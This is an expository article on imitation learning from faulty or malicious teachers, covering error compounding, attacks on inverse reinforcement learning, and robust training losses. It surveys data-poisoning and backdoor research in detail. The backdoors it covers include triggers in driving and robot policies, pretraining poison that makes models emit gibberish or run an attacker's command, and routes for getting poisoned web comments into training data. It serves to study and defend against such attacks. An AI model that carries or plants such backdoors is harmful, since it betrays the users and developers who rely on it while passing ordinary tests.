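# Imitation learning when some of the teachers are faulty or malicious

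## Learning from several teachers, and the ways a teacher can be bad

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the learner, learns a task by copying the behaviour of a teacher that can already do it. The teacher can be a person steering a robot arm, a planning program or another trained model, and papers also call it an expert, demonstrator or oracle. Engineers use imitation learning for robots, self-driving cars and language models, often because showing the right behaviour is easier than writing down a score that rewards it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as learning from one or more "proficient agents", and most methods assume that teachers are both proficient and honest. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) observed that most existing approaches treat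 every demonstration as trustworthy.

Many methods also assume a single teacher. Most of the studies surveyed in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) use data from one teacher and treat that teacher as reliable in every state. Large data sets seldom come from one such teacher. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give the examples of RoboTurk, which has robot demonstrations from 54 people, and Robomimic, which sorts its demonstrators into six types that differ in skill. Language models now learn from several teachers too. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained to imitate twelve specialist models, each strong in its own domain.

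### States, policies and returns

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each of $H$ steps, where $H is called the horizon, the learner is in a state $s$ and picks an action $a$. The environment then issues a reward and moves the learner to a next state, whose probability depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and a demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the teacher's actions in them. The return is the sum of rewards over one run, or episode, and $J(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected sum of rewards from state $s$ onward under $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ is followed afterwards. An imitation learner normally sees no rewards, but researchers still judge it by its return.

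Suppose a maze has ten junctions in a row. Each junction has a correct exit worth one point and a wrong exit worth none, and both lead to the next junction. Ten teachers supply equal amounts of data. Seven always choose correctly, for a return of 10, and three always choose wrongly, for a return of 0. At the sixth junction, a good teacher's value function is 5, because five junctions remain, including that one.

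### The standard methods

Behaviour cloning turns imitation into ordinary supervised learning, with the state as input and the teacher's action as label. From $n$ demonstrations the learner picks, out of the class $\Pi$ of policies it can represent, the one that makes the recorded actions most likely:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{(s,a) \in D} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $D$ contains every state-action pair in the demonstrations, including repeats. The method needs no rewards and no interaction with the environment. Where a state occurs often in the data, the best policy under this objective reproduces the frequencies of the actions taken there, so a clone of the pooled maze data gives the correct exit a probability of 0.7 at every junction. If the clone samples its actions, it scores 7 out of 10 on average and makes a perfect run 2.8% of the time (0.7 to the tenth power). In the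 recorded data, 70% of runs are perfect, but the clone samples independently at each junction, so it mixes good and bad teachers within a single run. With the same trained probabilities, a clone that always takes the most common action scores 10.

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) needs a teacher who can answer questions. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) first train the learner on a batch of demonstrations, then let it act for itself. The teacher gives the right action for every state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on these pairs together with all its earlier data. As this cycle repeats, the data come to cover the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues used a person's corrections to train a driver for the racing game Super Tux Kart, and a near-optimal planner's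 corrections to train a Super Mario Bros. player. A weak teacher may do worse here than in recorded demonstrations, because the method needs good answers in states the teacher would never have entered.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that explains the demonstrations and then trains a policy to maximise it. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, write the problem as a game,

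$$\min_{\pi} \max_{r} \; J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r),$$

in which one side looks for the reward function $r$ that most separates the teacher's policy $\pi_E$ from the learner's, and the other side adjusts the learner's policy to close the gap. The policy that results should do well under any reward in the class, including the true one. An old difficulty is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well; *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this degeneracy and offers heuristics for choosing among them.

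Adversarial imitation does not use an explicit reward. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) proved that, when the reward is unrestricted, inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning amounts to matching the teacher's occupancy measure. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it meets each state-action pair, with later steps discounted. Their method, GAIL, pursues this match directly by training a classifier to distinguish the learner's pairs from the teacher's, and training the learner to produce pairs that the classifier labels as the teacher's. "Adversarial" refers to this contest, not to malicious teachers. GAIL needs many runs in the environment but no further help from the teacher. On the pooled maze data, a perfect match would reproduce the 70/30 split and therefore the average score of 7.

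### How small copying errors compound

A cloned policy trains on the states that its teacher visits and then acts in the states that it reaches itself. One mistake can land it somewhere no demonstration covers, where a second mistake is likelier. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed what this can cost. Suppose that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the clone disagrees with the teacher with average probability $p$ on the states that the teacher visits. Then

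$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le H^2 p,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the teacher's policy. Some tasks do show this quadratic growth, so no better general bound in terms of $p$ exists.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally derives the square from a short sum. The clone makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $p(1-p)^{t-1}$. If it never recovers, it loses the reward for the remaining $H-t+1$ steps. Summing over $t$ gives an expected loss of about $pH^2/2$ for small $p$. With one mistake per thousand steps, a 100-step task loses 4.9 steps' worth of reward on average and a 200-step task loses 18.8. In the maze, a wrong exit loses only one point and the run continues. If wrong exits ended the run, the sampling clone would score about 2.3 instead of 7.

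DAgger can reduce the shortfall's growth to linear in $H$. Let $\mu$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the shortfall if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The shortfall is then at most $\mu H p$, with $p$ now measured on the states the learner visits. In the maze, $\mu$ is 1. In a task where a single mistake can't be corrected, $\mu$ can be as large as $H$, and DAgger loses its advantage over cloning.

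For more than a decade the quadratic bound was the standard argument for keeping a live teacher. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, weakened it considerably. They assume that the teacher is deterministic (always the same action in the same state), that $\Pi$ contains the teacher's policy, and that the learner uses the log-likelihood objective above. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

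$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible return and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the class. The horizon has dropped out. A task that pays one point at the end costs no more demonstrations when it gets longer, and a task that pays up to one point per step has $R = H$, hence linear growth. The proof counts whole runs rather than steps. Until their first disagreement the clone and the teacher visit the same states, so the chance that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever of the two is acting, and the shift from the teacher's states to the clone's costs nothing extra.

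If the learner fits a separate policy for every step, however, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$, the quadratic rate returns for tasks that give a reward at every step, and DAgger can still help. If the teacher sometimes acts at random, the number of demonstrations needed in such tasks can again grow with the square of the horizon, and in the worst case live queries do not remove the problem. A learner may also be unable to represent the teacher's policy, as when a human driver reads hand gestures that the car's sensors miss. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that such a learner has to practise in the environment to find out which of its unavoidable mistakes do the most harm.

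When actions are continuous, such as motor torques, copying error can compound exponentially with the horizon $H$, and longer demonstrations do not help, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025). *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a rate of $2^H$ for a policy that meets a standard bound on training error. A policy that accurately predicts $k$ actions at a time lowers this to about $(k+1)^{H/k}$, which is still exponential in $H$ and is roughly $1.5^H$ when $k = 4$.

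All of these guarantees compare the learner with its teacher, however good or bad the teacher is. Foster and colleagues state that $\pi^*$ need not be optimal. By their standard, a policy cloned from the pooled maze data succeeds if its average is close to 7.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, set a harder target. Their teacher takes the right action with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws one from a noise distribution, and the learner has to match the clean policy. From recordings alone, the number of demonstrations needed for a task of $H$ steps can grow as $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$, even if the learner knows the noise distribution exactly. For 10% noise, that factor is about 240 at 50 steps and 46,000 at 100. Roughly, this is because the teacher completes the task without a slip with probability $(1-\eta)^H$, so long clean recordings are very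 rare when a slip spoils the rest of the run. (In the maze a slip spoils nothing, which is why taking the most common action works so well there.) If the learner can query the same noisy teacher on its own states, the number of rounds it needs grows at most with the square of $H$. The equivalence between recordings and live queries that Foster and colleagues found for clean teachers therefore does not hold for noisy ones.

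### Four kinds of bad teacher

Noise is only one way for a teacher to be bad. The four kinds of bad teacher below differ in how their errors are distributed, which determines whether the errors cancel out or add up when a learner pools the teachers' data.

An unskilled teacher makes errors because part of the task is too hard. Skill usually varies from state to state. In an example from Beliaev and colleagues, one demonstrator is good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. An unskilled teacher's errors tend to be systematic, and several beginners can independently develop the same bad habit. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models this by having every teacher mix one optimal policy with one suboptimal policy shared by all teachers, in unknown proportions that differ between teachers.

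A randomly failing teacher knows the task but makes occasional, scattered errors through inattention, mistyping or a faulty sensor. For tasks with a fixed list of actions, Beliaev and colleagues also model low skill as random error, so the teacher's choices become uniformly random as expertise falls to zero. This is mathematically convenient, but it means that no teacher in the model can do worse than chance. The three bad teachers in the maze did do worse, each scoring below the 5 points they would have earned by flipping a coin.

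A faulty teacher, whether unskilled or randomly failing, means no harm. A malicious, or adversarial, teacher chooses its behaviour to damage or steer the learner. It may aim to make the learner fail in general, or to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Such a teacher has no reason to behave badly everywhere. *Divide and Repair* (2023) observes that many attacks alter the data only at certain strategic points, and its method tries to keep the sound parts of a damaged demonstration. In the maze, an attacker who cares about one junction could choose correctly at the other nine and look like a fairly good teacher, with 9 points.

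Malicious teachers who collude can also agree on which wrong action to show. Suppose that each junction had five wrong exits instead of one, and that six of the ten teachers were bad. If the six picked among the wrong exits at random, each wrong exit would get 12% of the data and the correct one 40%, so the most common action would still be right even though good teachers were in the minority. If the six agreed on one wrong exit, it would get 60% and the clone would learn to take it. Honest beginners who share a bad habit can mislead the clone in the same way.

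Much of the theory assumes the worst case, whatever a participant's motives. A participant is Byzantine, a term from distributed computing, if it may send anything at all, which covers both faults and attacks. The theory limits the corruption fraction, which papers define as either the share of participants who are bad, written $\alpha$ below, or the share of samples that are bad, written $\varepsilon$. In the maze both are 0.3, because the teachers give equal amounts of data. If the three bad teachers supplied half of all the recordings, $\alpha$ would stay at 0.3 while $\varepsilon$ rose to 0.5, and there would be a tie for the most common action.

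### Labels, queries and rewards

The same bad teachers can be easy or hard to deal with, depending on what other information the learner has. Teacher labels are the easiest help to obtain. Beliaev and colleagues give the example of chess games from players of unknown strength. The learner does not know who is good, but it knows who played which game and can use that to estimate each player's skill. If the runs in the maze data are cut into single steps and have no labels, the learner has only a pool of choices, 30% of which are wrong. Labels let it sort that pool into seven teachers who always agree with one another and three who always differ from them. Some methods also start from a trusted set, a small collection of demonstrations that someone has checked.

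The learner's access to its teachers also matters. It may have only recordings, or it may be able to query a teacher's policy in states it chooses. Queries are natural when the teachers are programs. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) gives the example of balancing load across a network of computers when several imperfect policies already exist. A query can also return more than one action, as in Solar Open 2, where the teacher supplies its full probability distribution over the next token, the unit of text that a language model predicts. But the system routes each prompt to exactly one of the twelve specialists, so the others cannot outvote a bad one. In federated learning, the learner may never see a demonstration, because participants keep their data and send only updates or predictions.

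Finally, the learner may or may not see the reward signal, which is the score the environment gives, not a reward inferred from the teachers. Developers sometimes have a reward signal and leave it out. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model that learns from seven specialists with the environment's grading switched off, so it learns only from the specialists' judgement of each token. In the maze, the reward would show which teachers are good after one run per teacher, because seven score 10 and three score 0. Without it, the learner can see only that seven teachers go one way and three the other, and has to assume that the larger group is right.

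## What bad demonstrations do to standard methods

Bad demonstrations can make a learner that trusts every teacher worse overall, or they can plant a specific behaviour in it. General damage lowers the learner's average return, so developers usually notice it in testing. A planted behaviour appears only in situations that ordinary tests leave out, so a learner with one can score as well as a clean learner. General damage depends mainly on the share of the data that is bad, whereas planting a behaviour can take a roughly fixed number of bad samples, however much good data there is.

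### Attacks on inverse reinforcement learning

*Generating Malicious Demonstration Policies to Exploit Vulnerabilities in IRL* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025) studies general damage to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The attacks target maximum entropy IRL, a widely used version that describes each state $s$ by a list of features $\phi(s)$, such as whether it is next to a cliff. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, $w \cdot \phi(s)$. The algorithm looks for weights $w$ that make the learner's average feature totals match those of the demonstrations.

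The attacker supplies a share $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrations and can change nothing else. Alipanah (2025), in *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, assumes that the attacker knows the environment, the honest teacher's behaviour and the true reward. Among policies whose average feature totals lie within a distance $d$ of the honest teacher's, the attacker picks the one with the lowest true return. A small $d$ forces the malicious demonstrations to resemble honest ones.

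If the learner matches the pooled feature totals exactly, its return is a weighted average,

$$J(\hat\pi) = (1-\varepsilon)\,J(\pi_E) + \varepsilon\,J(\pi_A),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the honest teacher's policy and $\pi_A$ the attacker's. The average of 7 in the maze follows the same rule. The attack therefore costs the learner $\varepsilon\,(J(\pi_E) - J(\pi_A))$, which is at most $\varepsilon\, d\, \lVert w^* \rVert$, where $w^*$ stands for the true reward weights. The damage can grow with the share of bad data, with how far the attacker may stray from honest behaviour, and with how much is at stake in the task.

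The experiments used 1,000 demonstrations at a time. In CliffWorld, a small grid, the learner has ten steps to reach a goal worth 10 points. It loses 1 point for each step and 10 for stepping onto the cliff. *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025) reports that making 10% of the demonstrations malicious lowered the trained policy's return by about 10 points. This was up to three times the harm done by making 10% of them random, even though the random demonstrations had to meet the same similarity limit. In the thesis, 10% malicious data did about as much harm in CliffWorld as 50% random data.

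These attacks were not especially stealthy. By the formula above, if malicious runs make up 10% of the data and cause a 10-point loss, they must score about 100 points below the honest runs, which means spending most of their ten steps on the cliff. Losses this large appeared only when the similarity limit was loose. When the limit kept the attacker close to the honest teacher, the damage was mild even if much of the data was malicious.

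Bad demonstrations did less harm in Four Rooms, a larger grid with 50 steps and a hazard penalty of only 3 points. Malicious runs still did more harm than random ones, but by a smaller margin. Alipanah attributes the difference to the larger number of states, longer runs and milder penalty.

### Why a wrong reward spreads the damage

When a learner copies behavior separately in each state, bad demonstrations cause errors only in the states where they occur. Errors can spread much further if the learner infers a reward instead. Different states share features, so a wrong weight on one feature changes the reward of every state that has it. The learner also uses the inferred reward to plan ahead, so an error about one state changes its choices in the states that lead there.

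Suppose a delivery robot can take a safe route of eight steps or a shortcut of four steps that passes a ledge. Each step carries a penalty of 1 point and passing the ledge adds 10, so the total penalty is 8 for the safe route and 14 for the shortcut. Bad demonstrations in one building lead the algorithm to estimate the ledge penalty at only 3. This lowers the shortcut's estimated total to 7, so the robot takes it. The robot makes this mistake where the routes split, some way before the ledge, and it will repeat the mistake in buildings where the attacker never supplied a demonstration.

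Alipanah's explanation for CliffWorld is similar. The algorithm may underestimate the danger of states near the cliff, so the trained policy takes unsafe shortcuts. Reading the inferred reward may not expose the error, because the true reward is only one of many that fit the demonstrations. Looking at the runs may not be enough either. In a preliminary test, Alipanah trained a neural network to compress each run into a short code, then looked for clusters among the codes. The malicious runs stood out less clearly in CliffWorld, where they do the most harm, than in Four Rooms.

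### Backdoors in behaviour cloning

Corrupted demonstrations also make behaviour cloning perform worse overall, as in experiments with simulated walking robots. But a cloned policy can pass every ordinary test and still contain a backdoor.

In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker changes only what the learner sees and leaves every recorded action correct. Suppose a malicious teacher in the maze always takes the correct exit, but puts a red mark on the wall at some junctions where that exit is on the left. A clone trained on these runs can learn that a red mark means left, and the attacker can later put the mark at a junction where left is wrong. The malicious teacher's recorded runs all score 10 and agree with the good teachers' runs, so a learner that ignores teachers who disagree with the majority would not exclude them.

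*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested such a backdoor in Car Racing, a simulated driving task with image input and five possible actions, using demonstrations from a trained driving program. The attacker could edit the recorded images but not the actions or the learner, and added a small patch to some of the frames in which the driver accelerated. When the attacker altered 5% of the acceleration frames, or 2.31% of the data set, a red patch made the trained policy accelerate about 96% of the time, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. Without the patch, the two policies earned almost the same average return, 839 and 841. Ordinary performance held up until the attacker had altered 70–80% of the acceleration frames.

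Kalra and colleagues then let the attacker show the patch up to 100 times while the car was driving. They compared random timing with critical moments, when the policy was almost certain that it should do something other than accelerate. The average returns were:

| Patch | Never shown | Random moments | Critical moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 833 | 795 | −4,732 |
| Visual noise | 858 | 842 | 577 |

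Accelerating on a straight road does little harm, but doing so into a sharp bend can cause compounding errors. The figure of −4,732 is imprecise, with a standard error of 1,179, but the loss is several times larger than the standard error.

Even a test that sometimes included the trigger could miss this backdoor. If one run in a thousand contained well-timed red patches, the average return would fall by about 5.6 points, less than half the standard error that Kalra and colleagues measured over 100 ordinary runs. However, the experiment covers only one simulated task, and the attacker must be able to put the patch in the car's view after training.

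Theory gives one reason why so little poison is enough. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a simplified classifier exactly. The attacker adds a trigger to a share $\varepsilon$ of one class's samples and, unlike the attacker in Car Racing, also changes their labels. If the model can only reweight fixed features, the trigger strength needed for a successful attack grows as $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$ when $\varepsilon$ shrinks. If the model learns its own features, as modern neural networks do, one of them can come to detect the trigger, and the required strength grows only as $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$. Cutting the poison by a factor of 10,000 then requires a trigger 10 times as strong, rather than the 100 times needed with fixed features. Accuracy on clean inputs changes in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible for small $\varepsilon$.

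### Robot policies that take images and language

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train them largely by imitation, often on demonstrations from many contributors. *AttackVLA* (2025) compares backdoors in several of these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. All the backdoors left normal performance intact.

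How well the backdoors worked depended on the attacker's goal. Backdoors that only had to make the robot fail succeeded almost every time. Those that forced one particular action, such as opening the gripper, succeeded 88–95% of the time on average. Those that made the robot carry out a whole task of the attacker's choosing succeeded 82% and 75% of the time on two sets of tasks, but 28% on a third, which contains longer tasks. An attacker may need only one bad movement to make a robot fail, because the errors that follow compound. Compounding errors also make it harder for the robot to complete the attacker's task, which requires staying on course for many steps.

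Attackers have since needed less data. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, poisoned 1% of the training data for OpenVLA-OFT, an open robot model. On one of the easier LIBERO task sets, the robot completed the attacker's task 86.4% of the time when the trigger was present, and it still completed 95.2% of its ordinary tasks.

A small percentage of a robot data set can be just a few recordings. The attack in *SilentDrift* (2026) poisons 2% of the data, or one recording per task, and changes the robot's movements only as it approaches an object. The real-world data sets in *State Backdoor* (2026) contain 100 recordings for each of five tasks, so its 10% poisoning rate means ten recordings per task, which a single contributor could supply.

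### A near-constant number of bad documents

Language models also learn by imitation. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. This is behaviour cloning, where the state is the preceding text and the action is the next token. Anyone who can publish on the web may therefore become one of the teachers.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and tried to plant a simple behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. These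 results contradict researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison.

The pattern also held for other behaviours and at a later stage of training. When Souly and colleagues trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model saw, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which could already follow instructions, to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse the rest. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. The models behaved normally when the trigger was absent. In the language-switching experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

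Part of the reason is probably that honest data seldom contain the trigger. Suppose that in three runs of the maze, malicious teachers hang a red lamp at one junction and take the wrong exit there. Every run with a red lamp then shows the wrong exit, however many runs the honest teachers supply. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by clean data.

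Backdoor attacks that use a fixed number of bad samples are a problem for defences that assume a fixed share. A typical guarantee limits the learner's average error when up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the samples is bad. An attack on 0.00016% of the tokens falls well within any such allowance. The guarantee may well hold even if the learner has a backdoor, because almost no ordinary input contains the trigger, so the backdoor adds little to the average error.

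Filters that limit the share of poisoned data can also let through more poisoned samples as data sets grow. Suppose a filter keeps poisoned text below 0.1% of the tokens. A data set of 260 billion tokens, the size used for the 13-billion-parameter models, could still contain about 155,000 poisoned documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, over 600 times as many as their attack needed. Recruiting more honest teachers has the same weakness, since it reduces the share of bad data without reducing the number of bad samples.

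Good data do dilute general damage, meaning a loss of average quality. If 90 more good teachers joined the ten in the maze, the average return of a clone that samples its actions would rise from 7 to 9.7. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) accordingly treats this loss as a function of the poisoned share of the data, in contrast to the fixed count of poisoned examples for planted behaviour.

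An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds of this for text posted in public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of web pages. About 72% of the comments they planted in stored copies of such pages survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the quality filters. Together, these rates give a 0.13% chance per page, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated posting.

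### More complex behaviours

Gibberish is easy to learn, and the threshold of 250 does not apply to every backdoor. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share, but across 161 fine-tuning runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour. The researchers trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests containing an ordinary-looking trigger text. The backdoor survived all later training, including a final stage with rewards. The agents never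 ran the command on a standard set of clean requests, and the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size.

The amount of poison mattered much more here than it did for gibberish. With a different, less effective trigger, cutting the poisoned share from 0.1% to 0.0005% (2,500 documents) reduced the success rate from 20% to 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, 2,500 documents is ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, and it produced only a weak backdoor.

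Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment. The attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend when they planted a preference between two competing companies. After clean instruction training, their smallest model kept about 40% of the preference, while models with 709 million or more parameters kept less than 15%. The preference had no trigger and could affect any comparison of the two companies, whereas the command in the first experiment depended on text that the later training may never have contained. So it's too early to say whether scale generally makes poisoning easier or harder.

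### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Adding clean data can even make a model learn a behavior that it didn't learn from the bad data alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users, without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

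Clarke and colleagues propose a simple explanation. In the poisoned lists, Michael's name always appears with the number task, so it is impossible to tell from those lists alone which of the two goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. When the researchers kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, the rate of German answers was 0% with no poisoned lists, 58.7% with 30% poisoned and 0% again with all of them poisoned. The harm therefore doesn't always rise with the corruption fraction $\varepsilon$.

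The effect can also occur without one language model copying another. When an image classifier was trained on a fixed set of mislabelled digits with a white patch, adding correctly labelled digits without the patch raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. But the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, and clean data from unrelated tasks weakened it.

Developers who vet teachers one at a time, by training a learner on each teacher's data and testing the result, could still miss a malicious teacher. The German experiment shows how such a teacher could supply data that do harm only when combined with the other teachers' data.

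## Training losses that tolerate a minority of bad samples

The simplest defence keeps every teacher's data and changes only the loss, the quantity training minimises. It needs no teacher labels, trusted set or reward signal, but good samples must outnumber bad ones.

Standard behaviour cloning minimises the average log-loss, $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which has no upper limit. The loss is 0.01 for a recorded action that the policy takes 99% of the time, and 9.2 for one it takes once in 10,000 times. A bad sample can therefore add more loss than 900 good ones, so the learner lowers its average loss by making bad actions more likely.

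### Robust Behavior Cloning

*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the average with a median. In its model, the data start as state-action pairs from a good teacher. An adversary then picks any share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs, up to one half, and changes their states and actions at will. The share $\varepsilon$ is a share of samples, regardless of who supplied them.

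Their method, Robust Behavior Cloning, builds on an old statistical estimator called median-of-means, which splits numbers into batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages. In its basic form the method repeats four steps:

1. Shuffle the $N$ pairs and split them into batches of $b$ pairs.
2. Compute the policy's average log-loss $\ell_j(\pi)$ on each batch $j$.
3. Find the batch with the median loss.
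4. Adjust the policy to lower its loss on that batch.

If 30 recorded choices at a single junction include three wrong ones and are split into ten batches of three, at least seven batches are clean. A policy that takes the correct exit 90% of the time has a lower average loss over all 30 choices than one that takes it 99% of the time (0.33 against 0.47), so ordinary cloning selects the 90% policy. But the median batch is clean, and on it the 99% policy has the lower loss (0.01 against 0.11).

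The version that Liu and colleagues analyse adds a second policy, $\pi'$, as a rival:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} \; \operatorname{median}_j \big(\ell_j(\pi) - \ell_j(\pi')\big)$$

The gap on each batch is the learner's loss minus the rival's. The rival $\pi'$ is trained to make the median gap large, and the learner $\pi$ is trained to make it small. Comparing two policies on the same batch removes the effect of the batch's difficulty, since hard decisions raise both losses. The rival could match the good teacher's policy, so the learner can keep the median gap small only by doing almost as well as the good teacher on at least half of the batches. In practice, each round takes the batch with the median gap, moves $\pi$ a small step to reduce the gap and moves $\pi'$ a small step to widen it. This heuristic may not find the exact solution.

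### Why the batches must be small

The method requires a batch size of $b \le 1/(3\varepsilon)$, which divides the $N$ samples into at least $3\varepsilon N$ batches. At most $\varepsilon N$ samples are bad, and each belongs to only one batch, so at least two thirds of the batches contain no bad samples.

This allows batches of up to 33 samples when 1% of the samples are bad, but only up to 3 when 10% are bad. At 20% the limit is 1.67, so each batch holds one sample and median-of-means becomes an ordinary median. When more than a third are bad, no batch size satisfies the condition, even though the corruption model allows $\varepsilon$ up to one half.

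Small batches make the loss less sensitive to real mistakes as well. With batches of one, a policy that is right on only 51% of the samples has a very low median loss. With batches of five, two policies that differ at only one of the maze's ten junctions agree completely on about 59% of the batches, because those batches contain no sample from that junction. The median gap between them is therefore zero, and the exact objective does not rank the better policy higher.

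The learner can also lose a rare but legitimate action. Suppose a task has one state, in which a good teacher goes left 90% of the time and right 10%. About 73% of batches of three contain only left turns, so the learner will always go left. That is harmless if both actions are equally good, but not if the teacher mixes them for a reason, as a poker player does.

### What the theorems guarantee

Liu and colleagues state two bounds. Both assume that the learner chooses from a finite class $\Pi$ of policies, that $\Pi$ contains the good teacher's policy $\pi_E$, and that the batches meet the size limit. The first bound measures how closely the learner copies the teacher. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. With probability at least $1 - c_1\delta$, where $c_1$ is a constant,

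$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_E} \big\lVert \hat\pi(\cdot \mid s) - \pi_E(\cdot \mid s) \big\rVert_{TV}^2 = O\!\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N} + \tau\right).$$

The average is over the states that the good teacher visits, and $\tau$ is the value of the min-max objective when training ends.

The second bound concerns the return. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one, so the largest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)$. With the same probability,

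$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) = O\big((1-\gamma)^{-2}\,\sqrt{B}\,\big),$$

where $B$ stands for the sum in brackets in the first bound.

The first term of $B$ matches the usual rate for cloning clean data and shrinks as $N$ grows, but the second term does not shrink. According to Liu and colleagues, $\tau$ contains a part of order $1/b$, which they equate with $\varepsilon$, plus whatever error the heuristic leaves. Collecting more data with the same share of bad samples removes neither part. The paper describes the method's error as scaling nearly the same way as that of ordinary cloning on clean data, but this applies only to the first term.

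The remaining error can make the guarantee empty. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 10\%$, the bound on lost return, ignoring constants, is about $10{,}000 \times \sqrt{0.1} \approx 3{,}160$, while the largest possible return is 100. The bound falls below 100 only if fewer than one sample in 10,000 is bad.

The proof also seems to have a gap. It multiplies a batch's loss by the number of batches, $M$, inside an exponential, to get a term that shrinks with $N$ even though each batch has only $b$ samples. It then moves $M$ outside the logarithm of the expected exponential, which is not valid in general. With two batches, the original expression can equal zero no matter how far the learner is from the teacher, while its replacement is positive. The rate in the first term may still be right, but this argument does not establish it.

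### How much of the error is unavoidable

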